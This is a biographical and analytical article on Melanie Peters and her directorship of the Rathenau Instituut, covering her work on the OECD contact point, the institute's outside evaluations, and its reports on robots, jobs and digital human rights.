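# Melanie Peters, director of the Rathenau Instituut from 2015 to 2021

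## Education and career before 2015

Melanie Peters (1965–2021) was a Dutch food technologist and toxicologist who directed the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague from 2015 until her death on 11 August 2021. The institute advises the Dutch parliament on the social effects of science and technology. Her colleagues there wrote in their obituary, *In Memoriam Melanie Peters*, that nobody matched her at making those effects tangible and understandable. Her earlier career helps to explain their praise. She had worked in university laboratories, for an oil company, at a ministry and for a consumers' organisation before she ran a university's public lecture programme.

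### Technology assessment and the institute's origin

The institute's field is technology assessment, the use of research and public discussion about a technology's likely social effects to inform political decisions about it. A safety engineer checks whether a refrigerator works and whether it can hurt its user, while technology assessment also considers the refrigerator's wider effects on society. Peters used the refrigerator as an example in *Data zijn het nieuwe plastic* ("Data are the new plastic"), an interview about the future of environmental policy. Import and tax measures made refrigerators affordable for everyone in the Netherlands. Once every household had one, people bought their milk at the supermarket, and the milkman disappeared from the streets. Peters took the story from a history of Dutch prosperity and concluded that an innovation succeeds only if technology, policy and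 the way people live fit together, and that the choices made along the way turn out differently for different groups.

The milkman's fate is easy to see in hindsight. An assessment is most useful earlier, when politicians can still change course but there is little to measure. This is one reason the work includes public discussion as well as research.

In 1979 Gerhart Rathenau, director of the physics laboratory at the electronics company Philips, led a committee on the social consequences of microelectronics. He was enthusiastic about the technology, according to the Holst Centre's *How can nanotechnology improve our quality of life?* (2021), a joint interview with Peters and the chip researcher Kathleen Philips. He also expected the chip and the personal computer to digitise much of society, and he wanted to alert the country in time. The debate he started led Wim Deetman, then minister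 of education and science, to found the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA) in 1986. The Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) recounts that Deetman explained his reasons at an online reunion of former staff 35 years later. In 1994 NOTA took Rathenau's name and became part of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW).

In a letter to the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2021), the education minister described the Rathenau Instituut's tasks as contributing to public debate and political judgement on questions that scientific and technological developments raise, and improving understanding of how the science system works.

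### From toxicology to public debate

Peters trained as a food technologist and took a doctorate in biochemistry. In its biographical note, the Holst Centre also calls her a "recognized toxicologist", which in the Netherlands normally means someone registered by a professional body. Her titles, "dr. ir.", are consistent with this training, since "ir." is the Dutch title for graduates in engineering and related technical subjects, including agricultural ones.

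She then did research at Imperial College London, the University of Texas at Austin and the Shell Research and Technology Centre in Amsterdam, according to the introduction to *Data zijn het nieuwe plastic*. She later said that she had learned at Shell how much more companies know than the government does, a point she returned to in her work as director.

After working in laboratories, Peters held posts at the Ministry of Agriculture and at the Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, and then directed Studium Generale at Utrecht University. The Holst Centre's English note refers to "board positions" at all three. This is probably a loose translation, since the Dutch introduction refers only to *functies*, or posts, where science, policy, politics and society meet.

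Neither biographical note includes dates for her posts before 2015, the name of the university that awarded her doctorate, or her job titles at the ministry, at the Consumentenbond and in her research posts. The order in which she worked for the three research employers is also uncertain, because the list may not be chronological.

Peters's last post before the Rathenau Instituut was director of Studium Generale, Utrecht University's public lecture programme, which she led while also teaching in the university's Liberal Arts and Sciences degree. She also sat on the board of SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies. In a farewell interview with SOMO, she said the internet had opened new possibilities for both SOMO and Studium Generale. She said anyone could now find and cite a report, and researchers came into contact with the people their work concerned much earlier,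 which she thought was good for public discussion. The board of the Rathenau Instituut pointed to her background as a director when it welcomed her as Jan Staman's successor in its report on 2014.

### SOMO and the National Contact Point

Peters served on SOMO's board for six years. Ronald Gijsbertsen, speaking for SOMO when she left, recalled that she linked subjects others discussed separately and then brought in people from her large network. She had ideas about what SOMO should study next, including gender, competition, and Chinese multinationals investing in Africa, where abuses had been reported.

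She left SOMO's board in August, almost certainly in 2014, to join the Dutch National Contact Point (NCP) for the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. SOMO's article does not give the year, but it mentions her coming move to the Rathenau Instituut, and *Openbaarmaking vacature NCP, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2014), in the government gazette Staatscourant, announced a vacancy from 15 July 2014. Her six years at SOMO therefore began in about 2008.

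The Guidelines are recommendations on responsible business conduct from the governments that endorse them, many of which belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They cover subjects including human rights, labour, the environment, bribery, consumer interests and taxation. Each government must set up a contact point to promote the Guidelines and handle complaints that a company has breached them. The Netherlands set up its contact point in 2000 as a committee of civil servants. After an evaluation in 2006, the government made it more independent, with members from outside the civil service.

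A new decree, the Staatscourant's *Instellingsbesluit NCP 2014* (2014), came into force a few weeks before Peters joined. Under it, the minister for foreign trade appoints a chair and up to four other members for at most four years at a time. Members need expertise in the Guidelines, skill as mediators and experience of society. They sit in a personal capacity, so Peters did not represent SOMO or any other group there. SOMO wrote that she had been "elected" to the "honorary" seat, although under the decree members are appointed and receive a fixed fee. Peters kept the seat after she changed jobs. Slides that her fellow member Lodewijk de Waal presented in October 2015 (de Waal, 2015) list her as one of four independent members.

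A case begins when someone submits a complaint, and the contact point decides whether to admit it. If it does, it offers its "good offices", a dialogue or mediation in which the complainant and company look for a solution together, and it may bring in an outside mediator. The decree requires the contact point to keep this mediation separate from any examination of whether the company followed the Guidelines. Afterwards, the contact point writes a final statement, with recommendations where they apply, even if the parties failed to agree or one of them refused to cooperate. The minister has a month to add findings, and the contact point then publishes the statement with any such findings. It can omit the statement only where confidentiality serves the Guidelines better. It cannot order a company to pay compensation or change its conduct at any stage.

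### Mediation or the courts

In the SOMO interview, Peters explained why she thought this was often a better route for victims than a lawsuit. People who suffer abuses by multinationals often cannot get justice. Many campaign groups respond by calling for new laws, but she had more trust in mechanisms that push a company into an agreement with the people it has harmed. She argued that legal proceedings tend to benefit the side with more time and better lawyers. She also believed that companies were more likely to get their way under regulation, and that damage to their reputation had more effect than a heavy fine. Victims often preferred seeing a company take responsibility to receiving money alone.

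She gave no cases or figures for any of this, so it is best read as the opinion of someone who had seen SOMO's programme on human rights and grievance mechanisms up close. Her point about lawyers is the strongest, since a community without money is at an obvious disadvantage against a multinational in court. What victims prefer is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies with the harm, since a family that has lost its income may need the money first.

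The obvious objection is that nobody can enforce the result. De Waal's slides class the Guidelines as "soft law". The Guidelines bind governments, which must run a contact point, but companies take part voluntarily. OECD Watch's *NCP The Netherlands* describes in detail how much this matters in practice. OECD Watch is a civil society network hosted by SOMO, so it sympathises with complainants. Its evaluation is also based on procedures from 2021 onwards, after the four-year term that Peters began in 2014, so it is evidence about the mechanism she defended, not about cases she handled.

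OECD Watch supports the objection on several points. The contact point's procedures do not require an agreement to remedy past harm, or even to commit the company to better conduct. A party that thinks the contact point has broken its own rules cannot seek an external review. Cases have had significant delays. The contact point has asked the government to impose consequences on companies in the past, but not in the five years before the evaluation.

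Peters's argument in particular faces a further difficulty, because she relied on reputation rather than a court order to put pressure on companies. Reputational pressure depends on publicity, but the contact point treats much of its procedure as confidential and advises the parties to avoid any publicity about the complaint, since this could harm the dialogue. That advice is sensible for a mediator, but it also lets a company talk for a long time under fairly little public pressure, and each delay makes that time longer.

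A company cannot end a complaint by refusing to take part. The contact point names the company when it publishes its initial assessment, and if mediation fails, it will in principle examine whether the company observed the Guidelines. OECD Watch cites the Aminigboko community's complaint against Shell as an example of such an examination. The contact point normally follows up on an agreement or its recommendations after a year. The Dutch government also considers a company's attitude to a complaint when deciding who may join a trade mission, and has promised to extend this practice to other forms of support.

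A peer review led by the Danish and Lithuanian contact points, which the OECD announced in 2026, was more favourable. The reviewers found the Dutch contact point trusted and much in demand, and the people they consulted praised its thorough handling of complaints. They too found frequent delays, which they attributed to high caseloads and increasingly complex international cases. The OECD's summary does not show how many complainants obtained redress or how they would have fared in court, so Peters's comparison remains unproven. It is most convincing for people who have no realistic prospect of a lawsuit and would usually get nothing without a non-binding agreement. For victims who have a good legal claim and can afford to bring it, the lack of any power to compel payment is a serious drawback.

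Peters knew that the contact point was hard to reach. She said many victims lack the organisation to file a complaint, are afraid, or know of no group that could help them. As a member, she wanted to make the contact point and the Guidelines better known, and to map local organisations to find out which skills they lacked. If there were too few researchers to establish the facts, she wanted the contact point to do research as well as mediate. The 2014 decree allowed some research, but only with public sources and the voluntary cooperation of those involved. In 2026 the OECD's reviewers found that the contact point's outreach still often reached the same networks.

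Some years later, in *Data zijn het nieuwe plastic*, Peters was more doubtful about relying on companies' goodwill. She said it was morally and intellectually right that polluters should take responsibility at the source, but that this was hard to enforce. She used the trading company Trafigura to show that mixing waste with oil and shipping it to Africa can be profitable. She described inspectors who enter into complicated conversations with a company about relative risks and recycling, which they then struggle to handle. She thought better enforcement had to start with more political will. She was discussing environmental inspection, not redress for victims, so she was not retracting her earlier view. But she did concede that talking to a company has limits when the company knows more and has money at stake.

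### Companies and their customers

In the SOMO interview, Peters also argued that a company serious about sustainability should not push its own responsibility onto consumers. She said that people everywhere have to choose quickly and without proper information, because production chains are far too opaque. Even SOMO and the Consumentenbond, both of which she had worked with, had trouble finding out where a product came from and who had made it, so an individual shopper could hardly do better.

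A company could argue that it sells what people buy, and that customers who cared would pay more for the cleaner product, only if customers can tell which product that is. Clearer labels would help and would weaken Peters's case somewhat, but a label is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of its suppliers. The Guidelines supported Peters on this point. Since a revision in 2011, companies have been expected to look for risks throughout the supply chain and to prevent or reduce the harm they find, including harm that a supplier causes.

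She also said that citizens and companies are constantly pressured to behave in one way or another, and she was irritated that people call this patronising only when it concerns sustainability or corporate responsibility.

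## Directing the Rathenau Instituut, 2015 to 2021

At SOMO, Peters had argued openly for her own view of how to deal with multinationals. The Rathenau Instituut, which she led from 2015, presents itself as having no interest of its own in the subjects it studies. Its director shares power with two boards.

### How the post works

The director's powers come from a ministerial decree, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009). The decree gives the institute two tasks. The first is to contribute to debate, including on ethical and legal questions, particularly for the European Parliament and both houses of the Dutch parliament. The second is work on the science system, which includes collecting and combining data and informing the cabinet and parliament, whether or not they ask. The institute may carry out research only to support these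 tasks.

The institute is not a separate legal entity. The KNAW manages it, employs its staff and represents it in law, but must safeguard the independence of its work. A separate board, with a chair and at most eight other members, decides what the institute studies. The KNAW's general board appoints the director in agreement with the institute's board. The director runs the institute from day to day, proposes the work programme, draws up the budget and carries out the decisions of both boards.

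Several rules limit what the KNAW and the minister can do. The KNAW must pass on the government's grant without delay, although it may refuse to approve the institute's budget if it gives reasons. If the KNAW and the institute disagree about the institute's independence, either board can take the dispute to the minister, who may appoint a mediator whose advice binds both. Every two years the institute's board adopts a work programme after consulting the KNAW, the minister and the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR). The minister adds an opinion and sends the programme to both houses of parliament, but cannot veto it. Every five years an outside committee evaluates how effective and efficient the institute is.

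### Peters's appointment

Peters announced in the autumn 2014 magazine of Studium Generale (2014) that she would start as director in The Hague on 1 February. She had led the lecture programme for eight years. In her farewell article, she wrote that she had arrived to find cupboards full of printed lecture collections, many of them out of date before they were ready, so she decided to record every lecture and put a summary online within a day. In 2014 nearly 17,000 people came to the lecture halls, and the website had almost 215,000 visitors. She had also learned that not all young people like being online, and that for every age group the best part was still meeting the speaker in person.

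Under her predecessor, Jan Staman, the institute had already prepared its programme for the next two years, the Rathenau Instituut's *Werkprogramma 2015* (2014). Staff had talked to members of parliament and policymakers, held focus groups with citizens and put a suggestion box on the website. These consultations added new subjects, such as smart farming. The programme had five themes:

- "intimate" technology that enters homes, bodies and relationships
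- innovation in large systems
- the international and regional sides of innovation
- the use of science in policy
- the effect of science policy on researchers

Gerdi Verbeet, who chaired the board, wrote in the foreword that Peters would lead the work.

Sander Dekker, the state secretary for education, sent the programme to the House of Representatives in March 2015 with a letter, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2015). He liked that the programme promised a limited number of reports. The letter lists seventeen studies and events, almost all due that year, including the study of robots and employment that the House had requested. Much of what the institute published in Peters's first year was therefore under way or planned before she arrived.

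### Democratic science

Peters set out her idea of the job in the introduction to the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual report 2015*. She wrote that Gerhart Rathenau had believed every citizen should take a full part in debates about advances in science and technology, at a time when the public was "seen but not heard". She called this "democratic science". She also argued for it on economic grounds, writing that businesses, researchers and even students need to think about the social and ethical implications of their findings from the outset.

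Her main example was the National Research Agenda, a government initiative to bring scientists, citizens and companies together. For the first time, the Dutch public could help choose research topics, and people submitted nearly 12,000 questions. The institute helped classify and analyse them. In June 2015 it held a conference in The Hague, where around 300 people advised on research questions for the coming years. They wanted research to reflect values such as privacy, curiosity, social equality and a vital democracy. Peters presented the findings to the agenda's chairs, Beatrice de Graaf and Alexander Rinnooy Kan.

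Peters concluded that democratic science was "at last, a vision realised". That was generous, since submitting a question gives a citizen much less influence than a say in which research gets money, and she named no project that went ahead because a member of the public had asked for it. People at the conference thought that public involvement should be ongoing, and Peters agreed that continued feedback on the results was needed.

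She also argued on practical grounds that the public more readily approves of research that takes its opinion into account, and that society makes more use of such research. She offered no evidence for this in 2015. The institute later tested part of the idea with case studies of public engagement in research on psychiatry, education and water quality, completed in 2021. According to its annual report for that year, the studies show that engagement can lead to more relevant results. Case studies of this kind cannot establish how often that happens.

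The institute's work on the science system called for a different approach. Each year it publishes an overview of government spending on research and innovation. In 2015 the figures showed that the government was cutting funding for public research organisations, including the national weather institute, and parties at both ends of the political spectrum used these figures. In an interview that the institute quoted in its annual report, Peters said its job was to make sure everyone had the same data. It took no stance on whether the amounts were adequate, leaving that to the parties.

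An October 2015 report on the future of Dutch research followed the same principle. It set out the policy options for members of parliament and policymakers, and what each would mean in several future scenarios. Barend van der Meulen, the head of research, spoke on the subject at a House hearing the next month.

Peters called 2015 a year of cooperation. The institute completed PACITA, a European project with fifteen similar institutions to strengthen the use of evidence in science and technology policy. It worked with the KNAW on how the two organisations managed their affairs. It also set up a Programme Board, an advisory group already provided for in the decree, with outside members from business, journalism, non-governmental organisations and international bodies. PACITA and the institute's ties with its sister organisations abroad predated Peters, but partnerships became a recurring theme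 of her directorship. In its obituary of her, the institute wrote that cooperation, for Peters, meant being aware of everyone's task and responsibility. It also meant getting parties with conflicting interests to talk, for example about nitrogen or about changing the DNA of human embryos.

### The dialogue on embryo DNA

The embryo dialogue is an example of this in practice. CRISPR-Cas cuts DNA at a chosen place so that researchers can alter it there. In principle, doctors could use it on an embryo to prevent a hereditary disease. A change made that early can reach almost every cell of the future person, including the egg or sperm cells, so later generations may inherit it. The decision therefore affects people who cannot be asked, which is a reason not to leave it to doctors and prospective parents alone.

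For three years, the institute and several partner organisations held conversations about this in community centres, theatres and schools, and at fairs. In its annual report on 2021, the year the dialogue ended, the institute concluded that the Dutch are not fundamentally opposed to the technique, but want strict conditions and would accept it only for specific purposes, such as preventing serious hereditary diseases.

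This result counts against both a ban on principle and leaving the choice entirely to parents. Legislators would still have to decide which diseases are serious enough, who judges individual cases and how safe the technique must be before anyone uses it. People who agree on "strict conditions" may disagree about all of these.

The method also limits what the institute could conclude about "the Dutch" in general. Going to fairs and community centres reaches people who would never respond to a government consultation, but those who stop to talk about embryos are not a random sample of the population. School pupils presumably had less choice about taking part. Conversations are a good way to learn people's reasons and the conditions they attach, but the institute would have needed a representative survey to find out how many people held each view.

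The cabinet then in office wanted five public dialogues on embryo research for new reproductive and medical technology, and the institute contributed to four of them, according to *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023), an outside evaluation by the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut.

### The last year and the succession

In 2021, for the first time since 2008, the institute held the presidency of European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA), the network of more than twenty bodies that advise parliaments on technology. At the end of April Peters chaired the meeting of its directors, who decided to write a joint publication on how countries had responded to COVID-19 and what they had learned. She also spoke online to the Portuguese parliament about why elected representatives need scientific advice, and explained to the House's Committee on Social Affairs and Employment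 what the institute could do for its members.

Peters died on 11 August 2021. EPTA presented the joint report at an online conference that autumn.

By its own count, the institute published thirteen reports and held thirty-one dialogue sessions over the whole year. It also sent eight Messages to Parliament, short advisory papers on current issues, including one on the proposed coronavirus pass. Public trust in science scored 7.4 in the institute's regular survey, the highest score so far. The institute warned that this trust could quickly disappear if the line between science and politics blurred.

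The board and staff wanted time to consider what kind of successor they needed. Henk de Jong, an experienced interim manager, took charge in October 2021, initially for at least six months, and stayed until Eefje Cuppen, a professor, became director on 1 October 2022. This gap between permanent directors probably explains why some accounts say Peters's term ended in 2022. The institute founded a Melanie Peters Prize for people who make an important contribution to public dialogue on science, technology and innovation, and first awarded it in December 2022, according to its *Zelfevaluatie 2017-2022*.

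### What the outside evaluations found

The Rathenau Instituut wrote in its obituary of Peters that her leadership had enabled it to make a "tremendous leap forward". Two outside evaluations that cover parts of her term are a useful check on this praise, since grieving colleagues can be expected to write warmly.

A committee chaired by Jacqueline Cramer, a former environment minister, wrote the *Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2012-2016* (2017). Peters was director for slightly less than two of those five years. The minister of education had appointed the committee herself, because Dekker, her state secretary, had chaired the institute's board for part of 2012. Simone Buitendijk, then head of the University of Leeds, chaired the next committee, which reported in 2023. Its evaluation covered 2017 to 2022, a year longer than usual because Peters's death had delayed it. Peters led the institute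 for more than four and a half of those years. Both committees were very positive about the institute and its independence, but neither assessed Peters separately from her staff.

**Parliament.** Cramer's committee wrote in its summary that the institute's visibility and impact in political debate had clearly increased since 2015, with much room for further growth. The date fits the obituary, but the evidence was thin. The committee invited eight members of parliament but could interview only one, who thought the institute's visibility was still rather low. Further on, the committee admitted that it had difficulty assessing the institute's contribution to political debate, and it relied on figures from the institute's self-assessment. In a study the institute commissioned from the consultancy Berenschot, focus groups scored its impact on policy at 72% and on political debate at 33%. Some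 of the progress may have begun under Staman, because the institute had employed a half-time liaison officer for parliament since 2014. Still, Buitendijk's committee found in 2023 that the institute had become more visible to both houses, so the improvement seems to have lasted.

**The wider public.** In 2017 the evaluators thought the institute's profile was not entirely clear to outsiders and its approach to the general public was rather diffuse. They recommended a plan for reaching more people, better use of social media and a two-page summary with every report. By 2023 the institute had a podcast and had run a social media campaign, and the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut agreed that it reached more of the public. But the committee also wrote that the institute had recently been less prominent, and urged it to be less modest. The committee gave no dates for this drop in prominence,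 which may partly reflect the year without a permanent director.

The change during Peters's term is easiest to trace in how the institute assessed the quality of its work. Cramer's committee had no agreed criteria for judging the scientific quality of an institute that does not mainly write for academic journals. It found the system of peer review unclear to outsiders and thought that this mattered for the institute's legitimacy. In 2018 the institute drew up a quality plan, and it later wrote an evaluation protocol. It then had six experts from the Netherlands and abroad review six of its reports. All six scored well on scientific integrity. Most other scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, but three were 2, particularly for clarity, because those reports did not state who their readers were. The methods and the use of scientific literature also each received a 2 once. The institute had chosen the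 reports itself, to cover its different tasks and methods, so the scores are encouraging but less independent than the committee's own judgement.

In 2016, under Peters, the institute merged its departments for technology assessment and the study of the science system, against the advice of an earlier evaluation. Its board and managers argued that researchers could no longer study science in isolation from technology and industry. Cramer's committee saw the internal logic but feared that the popular work on science statistics would push technology assessment into the background. Buitendijk's committee concluded that the institute had avoided this.

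In 2017 the KNAW said it no longer wanted to be responsible for an institute that did no basic research, sometimes advised on the same subjects as the KNAW, and published studies whose content the KNAW could not control. The Rathenau Instituut evaluation committee therefore proposed a separate foundation associated with the KNAW. Peters's institute was content with the existing arrangement, and the foundation was never set up. In 2019 a new governance document clarified who was responsible for what, and by 2023 both sides were satisfied.

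**Neutrality and public values.** The two committees gave different advice on how outspoken the institute should be. In 2017 the evaluators encouraged it to keep refraining from policy recommendations. In 2023 the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut argued that an independent body may take a position, provided that no outside interest influences it and that it argues its case well. When Peters said in 2015 that the institute takes no stances, she was talking about spending figures, which parties on all sides have to be able to trust. The 2023 advice was mainly about technology assessment, which involves values as well as numbers, so it does not clearly contradict her remark.

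The Rathenau Instituut recalled in the obituary that for Peters the societal perspective was "anything but a vague concept", because it stood for protecting public values such as inclusivity, justice and civil rights. Buitendijk's committee welcomed this emphasis but asked the institute to define public values more clearly and to explain how its researchers should use them. The request was reasonable, because a list of values does not help a researcher much when two of them conflict, as privacy and safety often do.

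**Staff and management.** The institute had about sixty employees, and on average ten left or joined each year, somewhat more than before. The 2023 committee attributed the departures to a lack of permanent contracts and clear career paths, and welcomed the steps the institute had since taken on both. Most of those who left found good jobs elsewhere, but they took knowledge with them and their replacements needed training.

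Until 2021 the coordinators of the research teams dealt with the director one to one. After Peters's death, de Jong brought them into a larger management team, at the request of the board and the staff. The Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut approved of the change, but found that roles were still not clearly divided between the larger team and the smaller one around the director. It also thought that the Programme Board, set up in Peters's first year, had been valuable in preparing the latest work programme, although many of its members were too distant to take an active part.

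## Robots, data and two proposed human rights

In Peters's first years as director, researchers at the institute wrote three advisory reports on digital technology. The first was about jobs, the second was about the values that digitalisation can damage, and the third proposed two new human rights. Peters argued for the reports' conclusions in forewords, interviews and speeches, and sometimes went further than the researchers had.

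### Robots and jobs

The House of Representatives decided to request the first study on 27 January 2015, five days before Peters took office. The Speaker, Van Miltenburg (2015), sent the request on 2 February. The House wanted to know what scientists had established about technology's past effects on employment, what effects they expected in the future, and what policies, such as training, could do about them. Steven van Weyenberg, a member for the liberal party D66, had proposed a larger study. The committee on public spending thought his question too broad to answer within a year, so the social affairs committee settled for a literature review, which it hoped would help to "demythologise" the debate.

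There were many myths about robots and jobs to dispel. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computers or robots could take over nearly half of all American jobs within twenty years. The Brussels think tank Bruegel calculated that 49.5% of Dutch jobs were susceptible to automation. In September 2014 Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs and employment, cited Frey and Osborne in a speech that started a public argument about robots.

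*Working on the robot society* (2015) was the institute's answer. Rinie van Est and Linda Kool edited it and wrote it with eight colleagues, some from the research organisation TNO and the Foundation for the History of Technology. They reviewed the literature and interviewed experts to check that they had not missed anything important.

Their evidence on the recent past was fairly firm. Since the 1980s computers had taken over routine office work such as bookkeeping and administration, which people with a medium level of education mostly did. Demand for that work fell, while demand for highly skilled and low-skilled work grew. Economists call this job polarisation. According to a Norwegian study that Van Est and Kool cite, broadband internet raised production and wages in companies, but mainly highly skilled employees earned more, and the wages of low-skilled employees fell.

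The future was much less certain. Economists had long agreed that new technology eliminates jobs in the very short term and creates others within a year or two, because the savings flow back into the economy. According to Van Est and Kool, this consensus had been weakening since 2010. They did not conclude that Frey and Osborne were right, however. Frey and Osborne had looked mainly at which tasks could be reduced to rules and given to a machine, and had paid little attention to the new jobs that technology creates or to how companies reorganise work. A call centre that writes a script for its telemarketers, for example, can move the work to a cheaper country, give it to freelancers or automate it. A worker can therefore lose a job or a permanent contract because of information technology without any robot replacing them. Frey and Osborne's forecast for nearly half of all jobs runs until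 about 2033, so the 2015 employment figures could neither confirm nor refute it.

In her foreword, Peters made the related point that a machine capable of doing a job does not replace anyone until customers are willing to use it. At the supermarket in The Hague's railway station, she saw long queues for the staffed checkouts and nobody at the self-service ones, and wondered why people with a train to catch would queue.

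Van Est and Kool advised politicians to work on innovation, education and the distribution of prosperity. The government should invest in digital infrastructure, as it had once invested in canals and paved roads. It should pay for retraining, and teach children digital skills, such as programming, and skills that set people apart from computers. It should also consider how to protect people who find work through platforms such as Uber and have no employer, and whether to regulate platforms that become monopolies. They deliberately kept the advice broad, and wrote that they had not investigated what effect these options would have in the Netherlands and that specific recommendations would need further analysis.

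Peters was more concrete. At a conference where Asscher also spoke, she called for a national "private robot" project and coding lessons in schools, according to the Rathenau Instituut's annual report on 2015. She modelled the robot project on PC-privé, a scheme that had helped people get a computer at home or at work. She credited the scheme to Gerhart Rathenau and believed it had given the Dutch a lasting advantage in computing. Verbeet, the board's chair, attributed the robot project to the study, but the study's summary of its advice does not include it, so the idea was probably Peters's own.

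The comparison with the PC is imperfect because a PC can run any program, so people who bought one for letters or games could go on to learn other things. The affordable household robots of 2015 vacuumed floors or mowed lawns, and owning one would have taught people little about automation. Coding lessons were the better idea, although they also prepare children for a labour market whose future needs are hard to predict.

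The Tweede Kamer's *Arbeidsmarktbeleid* (2015), a file of parliamentary papers on labour market policy, contains both the committee's letter of 16 June, which presented the Dutch original of the study, and Asscher's response of 30 November. Asscher recognised the main findings and thought they matched the cabinet's analysis, but put off a full answer until the Social and Economic Council, in which employers and unions advise the government, had reported. He had used the study to draft his questions to the council. The institute's annual report quotes him as calling both the study and a parliamentary round table on it "extremely valuable". In his letter he used those words only of the round table, though he did call studies like the institute's useful.

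At a committee debate in April 2016, reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Arbeidsmarktbeleid* (2016), Anne-Wil Lucas of the governing liberal party VVD complained that Asscher's letters contained no concrete steps, and handed him her own robot agenda. Van Weyenberg asked whether the VVD would stop voting against computer science as a school subject. Lucas replied that it was unwise to pick out one subject during a review of the whole curriculum. That review was also an obstacle to Peters's plea for coding lessons.

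The cabinet gave its full answer in February 2017, in the Tweede Kamer's *Arbeidsmarktbeleid* (2017). The ministers said that keeping people's skills up to date was a policy they would not regret, whatever happened. They rejected a basic income as a response to robots and left the longer-term questions to the next cabinet.

### Public values and the large platforms

In September 2014 the Senate adopted a motion by Arda Gerkens of the Socialist Party, who wanted the institute to investigate whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitalisation. Linda Kool, Jelte Timmer, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est responded in 2017 with the second report, *Opwaarderen* ("Upgrading"). In her foreword, Peters wrote that today's diaries are digital and have lost their lock, but that "we are not powerless".

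The researchers concluded that an ethics committee alone would not protect public values any better. In *Rol van de overheid bij digitale dataverwerking en -uitwisseling II* (2018), Kajsa Ollongren, the interior minister, gave the cabinet's reply to this report and to the institute's report on human rights. She agreed that new technologies could endanger privacy, equal treatment, human dignity and the right to a fair trial. In an interview with the Dutch IT magazine Computable, Peters gave a list of values that also included autonomy and protection against unequal power.

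The researchers wanted the cabinet to set out a single vision of what digitalisation means for public values and human rights, rather than rely on a committee. They proposed a national dialogue, regular debates in both houses, stronger supervisors, and a "digitalisation agreement" in which government, companies and civil society would record what each would do.

On supervision, Ollongren wrote that the cabinet planned to raise the data protection authority's budget by €7 million by 2019, nearly doubling it, and that the authority had already gained stronger powers to fine. This was an improvement, but only for personal data. Her paragraph on supervision contains no measure for a supervisor dealing with discrimination or human dignity, and she acknowledged that the government's public dialogues had so far concentrated on privacy. A company can process data lawfully and still treat people unfairly,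 so a privacy regulator can address only part of the problem.

In the interview Peters argued that governments should approach Google and Facebook before anything went wrong. Governments mostly regulated such companies by fining them afterwards. She thought they should work out which public values the companies could help to realise, and discuss this with them. She based this on what she had learned at Shell about how much companies know. In her view that knowledge gave Shell a duty to inform and protect its employees and others. She thought software developers had a similar duty, because they know their products better than any legislator and parliament cannot write a law that anticipates the next invention.

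Uber, for example, was mapping where people travel, so Peters said the government could ask it to help make transport more sustainable. Only Airbnb knew how many rooms it was letting in Amsterdam, while the city had to deal with the crowds. Peters supported firmer action there, saying Amsterdam was right to use its powers over public order even though Airbnb said it was not a hotel. She also asked whether the Dutch wanted all their data stored in America. She said the Netherlands had not yet thought the data economy through and needed a real policy on it.

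Talking to a company probably works best when it loses little by cooperating. Uber could share traffic figures without giving up its business, but Facebook makes money by using profiles to decide what people see, and a serious conversation about autonomy would put some of that income at risk. Peters admitted she did not know whether the platforms wanted the role she had in mind. She therefore makes a convincing case for talking to companies to get information early, but a less convincing one for talking to them instead of fining them.

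### The two rights

In a foreword for the Rathenau Instituut (2018), Peters framed digital policy in terms of fundamental rights, asking how digitalisation could contribute to the ideals in the Dutch constitution and in human rights treaties. The institute had already proposed an answer to the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union and drew up the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had asked the institute for expert advice.

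In *Human rights in the robot age* (2017), written with the assistance of Linda Kool, Van Est and Gerritsen examined how technologies such as care robots, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence in courts affect existing human rights. They found these rights a practical starting point for regulation but argued for two more: a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and a right to meaningful human contact.

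Measuring someone means collecting data on them, such as where they are or how they sleep. Analysing turns the data into a profile or a prediction. Coaching uses the result to influence what the person does next, as when a health app prompts its user to go for a walk. Before Peters became director, the Rathenau Instituut's book *Intieme Technologie*, whose English edition appeared in 2014, had already argued that people should not always have to accept digital monitoring and coaching.

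The second right adapts a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which scientists had called for "meaningful human control". Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French member of the Assembly, suggested in *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017) that human contact deserves similar protection where it is central, as in raising children and caring for elderly or disabled people. He based much of the report on the institute's advice and described the right as a choice between human contact and help from a robot.

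In her 2021 interview with the Holst Centre, Peters defined the second right more broadly, saying it should also apply when the government makes an important automated decision. She said of the first right that monitoring can be positive but also limiting, so there should be situations and places where nobody can monitor you.

An elderly woman who lives alone might have a robot that reminds her to take her pills, watches how she moves and calls a nurse if she falls. It would measure, analyse and coach her all day. The first right would let her switch off the reminders or keep the robot out of her bedroom and bathroom, though nobody may then notice if she falls there. An adult who understands that risk can reasonably accept it. If she has dementia, somebody else has to judge, and the right alone does not determine who that should be or how much weight her earlier wishes carry.

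Under the second right, the woman could ask for a nurse instead of the robot, but only if there are enough nurses. Kathleen Philips, the chip researcher interviewed with Peters, argued that technology is the only way to make healthcare scalable, and that it lets professionals concentrate on the relationship with the patient. This is plausible for a robot that lifts patients out of bed, since it spares nurses' backs and leaves them time to talk. But if the care provider uses the saved time to cut visits, the robot leaves the woman more alone. Under Peters's rule that robots should improve human relationships and never replace them, the provider could use the robot to give nurses more time with patients, but not to cut visits.

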